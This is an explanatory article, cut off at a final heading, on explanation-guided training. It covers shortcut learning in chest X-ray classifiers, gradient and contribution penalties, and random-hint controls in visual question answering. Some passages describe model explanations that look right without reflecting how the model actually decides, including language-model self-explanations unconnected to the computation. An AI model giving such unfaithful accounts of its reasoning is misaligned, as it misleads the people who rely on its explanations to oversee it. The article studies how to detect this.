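# What happens to model behaviour when a model's explanations become a training target

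## Reported reasons, actual computation, and how to tell which one changed

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of why a model produced a particular output. For an image classifier it is often a heat map over the picture, and for a language model it may be a paragraph of text. Developers first inspected explanations after training to find out what a model had learned. Some have since made explanations part of the training itself, scoring the model on whether its answers are correct and whether people approve of its explanations. Researchers call this explanation-guided training, or explanation regularization.

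Training can change a model's explanations, whether the model or an algorithm produces them, without changing how the model reaches its answers. Developers reward explanations that point to the right evidence in the hope that the model will also use that evidence, but seeing better explanations afterwards tells them little about whether it does. To find out, they need a measure of behaviour that was not used in training or in producing the explanations being judged.

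### A classifier that recognises the hospital

In a well-documented example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on pooled chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of each image to mark left and right, and the tokens often differ between hospitals. A network that detects the token can therefore infer the hospital, which is a good predictor of the diagnosis.

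Predictors like these are usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. To find out whether the unequal pneumonia rates were responsible for the drop, Zech and colleagues resampled the training data. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 for the original two hospitals and fell to 0.641 for Indiana.

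The token is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. In a simplified hypothetical case, a classifier detects pneumonia mainly by one hospital's token. Its developer notices, asks a radiologist to outline the lungs on every training image, and retrains the classifier with a bonus for heat maps that fall inside the outline. After retraining, the heat maps fall on the lungs.

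### Attribution, plausibility and faithfulness

The heat map is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One common method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the pneumonia score would move if that pixel became slightly brighter. Another method, occlusion, blanks out one patch at a time and records the change. A concept attribution scores ideas that a person would recognise, such as "cloudy lower lung" or "metal token". Some networks have such ideas built in. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept bottleneck model as a network that first converts the input into a list of concept values and then predicts the answer from that list. A value can still carry information beyond what the concept's name suggests, which is called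 concept leakage.

The radiologist's outline is a rationale, the evidence that a person says the model ought to use. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect or have marked as relevant. A simple measure of it is the share of the attribution that lies inside the outline. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well the explanation matches what actually drives the output. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measure it by altering pixels in order of their attribution scores. If the attribution map is faithful, the prediction should change quickly when the highest-scored pixels are altered first, and more slowly when the lowest-scored pixels are altered first.

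Before retraining, the classifier's map highlights the marker. No radiologist would find this map plausible, but it is faithful because the marker drives the diagnosis. After retraining, the map is plausible, but it is faithful only if it highlights what the classifier now uses, which is impossible to tell from the map alone.

A language model's self-explanation, such as a chain of reasoning, is its own written account of why it gave an answer. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's internal activations. Madsen and colleagues find that a self-explanation may give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation behind the answer, and that a probe shows that information is present in the activations but not whether the model uses it.

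### Three things the retraining may have done

The training may have produced a reporting response, in which the map's highlighting changes but the classifier still detects the marker as before.

A better outcome is that the classifier has actually stopped using the marker and now bases its diagnosis on the lungs, as the developer intended.

The classifier may also have replaced the marker with another shortcut, such as the position of the patient's shoulders. This substitution is also a real change in the computation, but the classifier still doesn't base its diagnosis on signs of disease.

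Accounting research is relevant because it has long separated changes in reported figures from changes in activity. *Firms' real and reporting responses to taxation* (Lester and Olbert, 2025) contrasts real investment with relabelling an ordinary expense as research to claim a tax credit. *Tax Avoidance Through Corporate Accounting* (Love, 2025) found that Texas firms moved costs into a favoured category with no discernible change in the inputs they used. Reporting rules can also change what firms do. *Accounting Disclosure and Real Effects* (Kanodia, 2007) argues that how accountants measure a firm's transactions strongly affects its real decisions.

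### Tests that tell them apart

Each outcome leaves a different pattern when the developer edits the images or collects new ones.

| What happened in the retraining | Marker removed | Only the marker visible | Only the lungs visible | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the highlighting changed | Pneumonia score moves as much as before | Diagnosis still better than chance | Accuracy poor | Accuracy falls |
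| The classifier now uses the lungs | Score hardly moves | Chance | Accuracy good | Accuracy holds |
| The classifier moved to another shortcut | Score hardly moves | Chance | Accuracy poor, if the new shortcut lies outside the lungs | Accuracy falls, unless the shortcut exists there too |

The two marker tests show when training has changed the classifier's reported reasons but not its use of the marker. They cannot distinguish a repaired classifier from one that has found a new shortcut, so a developer who planned only for the marker would mistake the new shortcut for a repair.

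Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, put the removal test into a formula:

Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x without the cue)

Here x is the image, c is the class the classifier predicted for it, and z_c is the score for that class. A positive Δ means the classifier relies on the cue. The score can drop a lot without changing the diagnosis, so counting changed diagnoses understates the reliance. Editing an image can also affect the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the cue, and Wang and Lu discarded image pairs with obvious editing artefacts.

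DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The marker more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. As a control, they also swapped random patches of the same size. This changed the output significantly less, so the effect came from the marker and not from the cutting and pasting.

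Dembinsky and colleagues measure accuracy on images that contain only the relevant object and on images that contain only the shortcut, then subtract the second from the first. A negative result means that the shortcut dominates. *Mask of truth* (2024) applies the idea to chest X-rays, hiding the lungs in one set of images and everything else in another, and enlarging the masks step by step. Researchers can also test a model with a marker that conflicts with the diagnosis. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes two test sets of X-rays with an added watermark. The watermark for a condition appears on the X-rays of every patient who has it in the first set, and of every patient who does not in the second. A classifier that depends heavily on the watermark should do very well on the first set and very badly on the second.

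The most natural test is to try the classifier on images from a new hospital, because nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance. The COVID-19 detectors of DeGrave and colleagues lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a different source. But this test can miss shortcuts that both sources share. Patient positioning differed between sick and healthy patients in both of their datasets, so a classifier could use it and still do well on outside images. In a starker case from Zech and colleagues, a classifier detects the chest tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. It would pass the test at any hospital that follows the same practice, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

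Substitution is the hardest outcome to rule out, because an X-ray contains so many possible shortcuts. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it got more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images right without needing the token. When they divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. With so many such regions, some of the evidence probably lies over the lungs, where a map that highlights it would look right even if the network were using it as a shortcut.

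In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, though their training involved no explanations. They built pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. They then used a method that reweights the training data according to one labelled shortcut, the background. The accuracy lost on cars with an unusual background fell from 14.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but the loss on cars beside an unusual object rose from 11.3 to 26.9 points, a trade-off that only a separate test for each shortcut could reveal.

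The same pictures show a weakness in removing one cue at a time. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. When one cue was unusual, the model could still rely on the other. Removing the metal token may likewise have little effect on a classifier that can still recognise the hospital from the rest of the image.

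This testing is necessary because better highlighting does not reliably accompany better behaviour. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) often found one without the other in tests on real chest X-rays. In a pneumonia task, they made the disease correlate with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, then reversed the correlation in the test images. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.20, far worse than guessing. A method that discourages the network's internal activations from changing when pixels outside the doctors' boxes are scrambled raised the AUC to 0.68, even though the overlap between attribution and boxes fell from 0.10 to 0.08. In a second task, detecting enlarged hearts, they directly penalised attribution outside the marked area. The data had no link between disease and hospital, so there was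 hardly any shortcut to correct, yet overlap rose from 0.48 to 0.55 while the AUC went from 0.93 to 0.94.

### Two ways to train on an explanation

The retraining in the X-ray example adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = L_task + λ·L_explanation

L_task is large when the diagnoses are wrong. L_explanation is large when the explanation is wrong. It could be, for example, the share of the attribution that falls outside the lungs. The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. At each step, the training algorithm computes how a tiny change in each weight would alter L, then adjusts the weights to lower it. This requires L_explanation to be differentiable with respect to the weights. If the attribution is itself a gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, the algorithm has to differentiate a second time, with respect to the weights.

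Such a penalty can fall to zero while the classifier still uses the shortcut. Suppose the marker's brightness, m, ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully bright), and its contribution to the pneumonia score is zero below m = 0.4, rises steeply, and stays constant above m = 0.6. At m = 1, the gradient is zero and the heat map leaves the marker dark, but removing the marker still makes the score collapse. Occlusion would catch this case because it blanks out the whole marker, but a developer who used gradients for both training and inspection would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been repaired.

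Written explanations call for another method, because a sentence is a series of discrete word choices and its judge may be a person or a separate model. Here the developer lets the model produce an output y, and a scorer returns a single number, the reward R(y). The aim is to raise the average reward. If π(y) is the probability that the model produces y, that average is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all possible outputs. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, its gradient is

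E[R·∇log π]

where E stands for the average over outputs sampled from the model. The reward enters only as a multiplier, a fixed number for each output, so nothing has to be differentiated through the scorer. In practice the algorithm samples some outputs and adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. It often subtracts the average score first, which makes below-average outputs less likely.

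Suppose the X-ray model writes short reports, and a grader gives 1 point to any report that cites a finding in the lungs and 0 to the rest. "Pneumonia, because the lower left lung is cloudy" earns the point, so the update makes the whole sentence more probable, including the diagnosis. Training can only reinforce the kinds of reasons that the model already writes in some of its samples. The diagnosis may depend on some of the same weights as the wording, so the update could also change how the model reaches the diagnosis. But the reward does not require that change, because the sentence about the cloudy lung earns the same point whether the model based its diagnosis on the lungs or on the metal token.

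## Penalising a classifier for looking at the wrong features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the attribution penalty for neural networks in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). They were motivated partly by a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data had received better care. Ross and colleagues reasoned that if an explanation faithfully describes a network's behaviour, forcing the explanation to match expert knowledge should change the behaviour too. This argument depends on the explanation being faithful. A gradient correctly describes the network very close to one input, but may describe it poorly further away.

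### The loss

A person first marks the features that the network should ignore. The marks form a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to training example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary task loss. Here ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term is small when the network gives high probabilities to the correct classes.

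The second term scores the explanation by adding up the log probabilities of all the classes and measuring how quickly that sum changes as feature d changes. Multiplying by A_nd limits the penalty to marked features, and squaring penalises upward and downward slopes equally. The term's weight, λ₁, corresponds to λ in the general formula. The third term is a standard penalty that keeps the network's weights, θ, small.

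Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because many good models have small gradients there for inputs they classify with confidence.

They used log probabilities because these worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests a reason. Suppose the network computes a score z and turns it into a probability ŷ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the probability is ŷ(1 − ŷ)·∂z/∂x, which almost vanishes once the network is confident. At ŷ = 0.99, the factor multiplying ∂z/∂x is only 0.0099. The slope of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2ŷ)·∂z/∂x, and its factor at ŷ = 0.99 is −0.98. A network penalised on this second slope therefore cannot avoid the penalty simply by becoming more confident.

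λ₁ is hard to choose because developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out validation data, and if those data contain the same shortcut, a network that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size, which in most of their experiments meant λ₁ = 1,000. Changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value made the penalty outweigh the task loss and reduced the network to random guessing.

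If A contains only zeros, the penalty disappears. If it contains only ones, the penalty makes the network less sensitive to every feature, which alone can improve accuracy on new data. A gain in accuracy therefore does not show that the human marks caused it. In later work by others, random marks sometimes helped as much as human ones.

### The 2017 experiments

Ross and colleagues used a small network throughout, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. Their first dataset contained artificial five-by-five-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify the images by the corners or the top row, and without a penalty it consistently learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant,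 the large gradients moved to the top row. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, though 50 were enough if every training batch included marked examples.

Both rules give the right answer on every image, so accuracy could not show which one the network was using. The evidence that it had switched rules came from the gradients, which the penalty had acted on directly.

In the next experiment, which had a better check, the researchers joined two well-known datasets so that each row held four measurements of an iris flower and 30 of a breast tumour. The flower's species matched the tumour's class. An ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy on test rows, but 81% on the same rows without the flower measurements. When the researchers marked the flower measurements as irrelevant during training, accuracy was almost exactly the same with or without them in the test rows.

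This dataset also exposed a weakness in LIME, a popular explanation method that alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. LIME found only one important feature, a tumour measurement. But the 11-point drop shows that the network relied on the flower features, as its gradients had indicated.

The best-known experiment used Decoy MNIST, a modified version of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The researchers added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images (255 − 25y for digit y) but was random in the test images. The ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers penalised gradients on the squares, test accuracy rose to 96%, the level the same network reached on standard MNIST.

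The fourth dataset contained posts from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The network identified which group a post came from with 94% accuracy, partly by using words with no obvious connection to either subject, such as "edu" for atheism. Nobody marked the irrelevant words in this dataset, so the experiment did not measure the accuracy of a network trained with human marks.

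The results on the digits and the tumours are evidence that the penalty changed the models' behaviour. In the Decoy MNIST test images the square carries no information about the digit, so a network that relied on it would make many mistakes, however good its gradients looked. Test accuracy depends only on the network's answers, and training could not have rewarded accuracy on these images, because the square was informative in every training image. The penalised network also matched its accuracy on ordinary MNIST, and since the test images differ from ordinary MNIST only in the square, it can hardly be relying on the square. Ross (2018) concluded in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions", and that conclusion is justified for these two datasets.

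However, the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was because they had planted it, and they had left enough other information in the data for the classifier to solve the task. A developer working with hospital X-rays may have neither advantage.

### Forbidding the last explanation found

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cases in which nobody knows what to mark:

1. Train a network with no marks.
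2. In each training example, mark every feature whose gradient is at least some fraction (often 0.67) of the largest gradient.
3. Train a new network with those features penalised.
4. Add the features with large gradients in the new network to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

The result is a series of networks that tend to rely on different features, and an expert can choose among them. On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and its predictions were random, as expected if only two rules work. On the flower and tumour data, later networks did worse in training but better on test rows without the flowers. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, but by the last repetition some networks were using the grey squares again. On the discussion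 posts, the most influential words changed from one network to the next, and test accuracy was unstable.

The procedure can fail even on very simple data. Ross describes a case with two features, either of which is enough to separate the classes. The first network tends to use both, so the procedure marks both at once. Every later network then faces the same penalty on both features, so the penalty doesn't make it differ from the others. Ross instead trained two networks together and penalised them for having similar gradients, which produced one network for each feature.

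### Why a small gradient does not prove disuse

As with the marker's brightness in the X-ray example, a gradient can be close to zero even though the feature matters. Training can push a network into that state. For example, suppose the network should ignore a feature x that takes only the values −1 and 1 in the training data. Its effect on the output is f(x) = tanh(kx), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Training can change k, which sets how steep the curve is in the middle. The slope at either training value is k(1 − tanh²k).

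| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = −1 and x = 1 | −0.76 and 0.76 | about −1.00 and 1.00 |
| Slope at x = −1 and x = 1 | 0.42 | 0.0009 |
| Squared slope, as in the penalty | 0.18 | 0.0000008 |
| Slope at x = 0 | 1 | 5 |

Raising k from 1 to 5 cuts the squared slope at the training examples by a factor of more than 200,000, but the feature's effect on the output grows by almost a third. The steep part of the curve now lies around x = 0, where there are no training examples and so the penalty doesn't apply.

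The log probabilities in the 2017 loss protect against this when the levelling-off happens in the final step, where the network turns its score into a probability. They do not help when it happens in the hidden layers, because ∂z/∂x then approaches zero. On Decoy MNIST, a network could in principle have learned a function that is flat at each of the square's ten shades and steep between them. It would then have incurred almost no penalty while still identifying the digit from the square. The recovered test accuracy is evidence that the network did not learn such a function.

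Real networks have flat regions, where the output barely changes as the input changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan looked for them in Inception, an accurate image classifier, by gradually brightening pictures from black. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), they report that for most images the output had levelled off by a fifth of full brightness. Ross found that when the penalty was much larger than the task loss, training tended to set the gradients to zero in some areas, usually near the edges of the training data.

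Ross's thesis also gives a practical example from research on adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. A common attack uses the classifier's gradients to decide how to alter each pixel. The attack appeared to fail on two of three datasets against networks trained with a defence called distillation. These networks' gradients had become so small that the computer treated them as zero, so the attack left the images unchanged. When Ross tried images altered with another network's gradients, the distilled networks did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse.

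### Scoring contributions instead of slopes

One remedy is to measure how much a feature contributes to the output, relative to a reference input in which the feature is absent or neutral. In a linear network, this contribution is the slope multiplied by the change in the feature, so measuring it instead of the slope makes a difference only if the network is nonlinear.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

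IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores for all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), so any change in the output must show up in the scores. In the tanh example, with x′ = 0 and x = 1, the score rises from 0.76 to about 1.00 as k goes from 1 to 5, so a penalty on it would push k down, as intended. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the result still depends on the choice of reference. With k = 5 and a reference of 0.8, which is on the flat part of the curve, the score would be only 0.0006.

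Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, built their penalty on another contribution score, contextual decomposition. The method follows a chosen group of features through the network and splits the output, layer by layer, into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

Here g(x) is the set of class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, β is the part due to the chosen group, and γ is everything else. The penalty is the distance between β, converted to the scale of probabilities, and a target set by the developer. The target is zero for a feature the network should ignore. In the tanh example, x is the only feature, so β is the whole output and flattening the curve at its ends would not hide x's contribution.

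Rieger and colleagues compared this penalty with the 2017 one. In their colour task, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test set inverted the colours. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so they could not mark a separate region. Instead, they penalised the contributions of single pixels, since one pixel can reveal a colour but not a shape. In the skin-cancer task's photographs, a coloured patch appeared beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the cancers.

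| Test | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Contribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST, accuracy | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Coloured digits with inverted colours, accuracy | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| Skin photographs without patches, AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

On Decoy MNIST the gradient penalty did at least as well as the contribution penalty, so flat regions were evidently not a serious problem there. On the coloured digits only the contribution penalty beat guessing (10%), and the network still got most of the digits wrong. The contribution penalty may have done better there more because it separates the information in individual pixels from the information in combinations of pixels than because it avoids flat regions.

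The skin-cancer comparison is less informative. The gradient penalty needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and could not search widely for good settings, which may explain part of its poor result. The contribution penalty's gain was also small, from 0.87 to 0.89, and leaving the photographs with patches out of the training data gave 0.88. The researchers also noticed that a ruler appeared in roughly 13% of the cancer photographs and 5% of the benign ones. The networks trained with and without the penalty both used this shortcut, because nobody had marked the rulers.

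Contextual decomposition also has the practical drawback of needing a separate rule for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) gives this as a reason to prefer a penalty based on a variant of integrated gradients.

### Changing the marked features during training

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) took the more direct approach of training the network to keep giving the right answer when the features marked as irrelevant are altered. One version searches for the most damaging alteration and trains on it. This tests the network on inputs that differ from the original examples, where a gradient penalty has no direct effect.

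One comparison of the methods used a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy filled half the image and could be on either side. Ordinary training reached 15.1% accuracy, contextual decomposition 14.5%, the gradient penalty 72.5%, and training on the most damaging alterations 67.6%. Combining the last two raised accuracy to 96.9%. Searching for damaging alterations becomes difficult when many pixels are marked, which helps explain why that method did not succeed alone.

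Heo and colleagues also measured the gradients after training. The typical gradient on the decoy, which the penalty is meant to reduce, was only 0.0023 with the penalty, compared with 6.7 for a related method that also trains on altered inputs. But the decoy's gradient was 0.26 times the digit's with the penalty and 0.05 times with the other method, so the penalty had probably flattened the network's response to the whole image, including the digit. The two methods had similar accuracy (72.5% and 68.1%) despite the large difference in decoy gradients.

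Penalties of this kind are still used. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise the squared attribution to a concept inside the network instead of to pixels. With this penalty, a classifier trained on pictures of birds in which the background always matched the type of bird reached maximum accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

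How well the penalty appears to work depends on the explanation method used to check it. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, applied the 2017 penalty to decoy digits and measured how much of each explanation fell on the decoy. The score fell from 23.1% to 0.0% for gradient maps, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Test accuracy supports the gradient result, since it rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same as for a network trained on digits without decoys.

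Attribution maps can also change while predictions hardly do. On skin photographs, the same penalty cut the gradient map's score for the marked patches from 33.2% to 16.6%, while accuracy went from 88.4% to 88.1%. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that such penalties improved maps more than behaviour.

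## When random hints worked as well as human ones

On Decoy MNIST, the best evidence that the gradient penalty worked was higher accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer helped. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, showed that such a gain can have nothing to do with the explanations. They examined two methods that train a model to rely on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. When they replaced the human marks with random ones, accuracy rose just as much.

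### Questions a model can answer without looking

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about an image, usually by picking from a list of more than a thousand candidates. Many questions are easy to guess without looking at the image. For example, a model that always answers "yellow" when asked the colour of bananas will usually be right. Researchers call a model visually grounded if it bases its answers on the relevant parts of the image.

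The VQA-CPv2 dataset (CP stands for "changing priors") penalises this kind of guessing. As *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) describes, its creators sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They grouped all the examples with the same question type and answer, then assigned each group at random to the training set or the test set. The most common answer to "What sport ..." might therefore be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that has memorised the usual answers should do badly.

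### HINT and SCR

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. These maps covered about 6% of the data. An object detector first divides each image into regions. Each region then gets a human score, E_in/(E_in + E_out), where E_in is the map's average value inside the region and E_out is its average value outside. The network's own score for region r, written α_r, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region. The loss is

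L = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ·L_task

The sum covers every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. The method compares rankings because the two sets of scores are on different scales. The task loss has weight λ.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the network's attention weights, which control how much information from each region reaches the later layers. The weights became more like the human maps, but the model relied on language as much as before because the later layers could still ignore the image. HINT did better, reaching 46.7% on VQA-CP, 7 percentage points more than the same model without it. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that models trained this way use evidence similar to what people use.

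The other method, SCR, comes from Wu and Mooney's *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019). It only divides regions into important and unimportant ones. It penalises the network if an unimportant region has a larger gradient for the correct answer than an important one does, or if the region that matters most for the correct answer has a larger gradient for a wrong answer than for the correct one.

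### Replacing the human hints

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network with each method, using four kinds of hints. The first came from people. For the second, they subtracted each human score from 1, so the regions people had found least useful became the most important. The other two were sets of random scores, one that stayed fixed and one that changed with every pass through the training data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

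| Hints | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Human, reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

The kind of hint made no statistically significant difference to test accuracy. On about 90% of the test questions, the network trained on human hints and a network trained on another kind of hint were either both right or both wrong.

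The human hints did affect the explanations somewhat. With HINT, the rank correlation between the network's region scores and the human ones rose from 0.01 to 0.10 with human hints, compared with about 0.05 with random hints. But even with human hints, the network's most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

### Why accuracy rose anyway

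Shrestha and colleagues propose that both methods made the network forget some of the language patterns it had learned in training. This would account for the drop in training accuracy. It also fits the results on VQA v2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing. With human hints, both methods lowered accuracy there from 64.4% to 61.3%.

Nearly all of the gain on VQA-CPv2 came from yes/no questions, where the more common answer was "no" in training and "yes" in the test. With human hints, HINT raised accuracy on these questions from 41.1% to 65.2%. Accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions with a number as the answer, and from 47.2% to 47.5% on the remaining questions. A network that becomes less likely to answer "no" to yes/no questions will answer "yes" more often, which is usually correct on this test.

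Teney and colleagues, including all three researchers behind the random-hint study, showed that a high yes/no score means little on this test. They wrote a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, more than any published method they compared it with. They also found that most researchers had used the test set to choose their models' settings, which favours any setting that happens to reverse the answer patterns learned in training.

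To test their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues built a simpler regulariser, an extra loss term that limits how closely a network fits its training data:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ·BCE(P, 0)

P is the list of scores between 0 and 1 that the network gives to the candidate answers, A is the list of correct scores, and 0 is a list of zeros. BCE, binary cross-entropy, grows as the scores move away from their targets. The second term penalises a high score for any answer, right or wrong, and does not use image regions. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, and applying it to all of the training data raised it to 48.2%.

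With λ = 1 and the term applied to all the data, a network that could fit any scores would minimise this loss by halving every score, which would not change its top answer. So the gain probably comes from disturbing a trained network during brief fine-tuning, as Shrestha and colleagues' account suggests.

Teney and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning on the questions with human attention maps might help whatever the hints are, because those questions happen to have answers closer to those in the test set. But the simple regulariser did as well without singling out those questions, so this skew is not needed to explain a gain of 8 points.

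### Better maps without better generalisation

Shrestha and colleagues varied the hints and measured accuracy. Viviano and colleagues compared several ways of training on marked regions to test whether the methods that generalised best also produced the most accurately placed attributions.

The simplest method, masked training, shuffles the pixels outside the marked region and trains on the result, without using any explanation. Two other methods work on the network's internal activations. One, which raised the AUC in the pneumonia test, penalises changes in the activations. The other trains a second network to distinguish the shuffled image's activations from the original's, and rewards the classifier when the second network fails. The last two methods, the 2017 penalty and GradMask, penalise gradients outside the marked region. GradMask uses the gradient of the difference between the two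 class scores.

The researchers first tried these methods on artificial images containing one or two crosses. In training, the position of a small box in a bottom corner indicated the number of crosses, but in the test this relationship was reversed. An ordinary network learned to use the box and had a test AUC of 0. On these images, better-placed attributions came with better generalisation.

Random hints did not work as well as human ones on chest X-rays, as the pneumonia task showed. The researchers also set up a version of the enlarged-heart task with a shortcut. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one of two hospital datasets, and in the test 90% came from the other. The marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the image. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the marked region and the most highlighted pixels, divided by the total area they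 cover together.

| Training method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

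Masked training gave the best AUC on the heart data, with slightly less overlap than ordinary training. GradMask gave the best overlap on the pneumonia data, but its predictions were no better than guessing. The 2017 penalty's poor results are weak evidence of how well it works, because the automatic search for settings selected the smallest λ in its range, 0.0001.

Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and that the shifts between training and test data were large. They also tuned on validation images in which the correlation was already reversed, which gave them an advantage. When they repeated the pneumonia task with validation images that resembled the training set, no method scored above 0.43. A developer would need validation data from a different setting than the training data to get the gains in the table.

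### A placebo for explanations

In a drug trial, some patients receive a placebo so that researchers can separate the drug's effect from the effects of simply being treated. Random hints do the same job for explanation-guided training. The placebo network gets the same loss, the same weight on each term and the same training examples, and only the marks differ. The gain in accuracy then splits into two parts:

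human − baseline = (human − placebo) + (placebo − baseline)

With fixed random hints as the control, the human hints account for 0.1 points of HINT's 8.1-point gain and 0.0 points of SCR's 9.0-point gain. Everything else about the training accounts for the remaining 8.0 and 9.0 points.

A placebo is most needed when a model can improve just by losing a habit. A network that loses its habit of answering "no" will get many of the "yes" questions right. On Decoy MNIST, a network that stops using the grey square still has to choose among ten digits, so its recovery to 96% is stronger evidence that it had learned to recognise them.

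### Human marks that beat random ones

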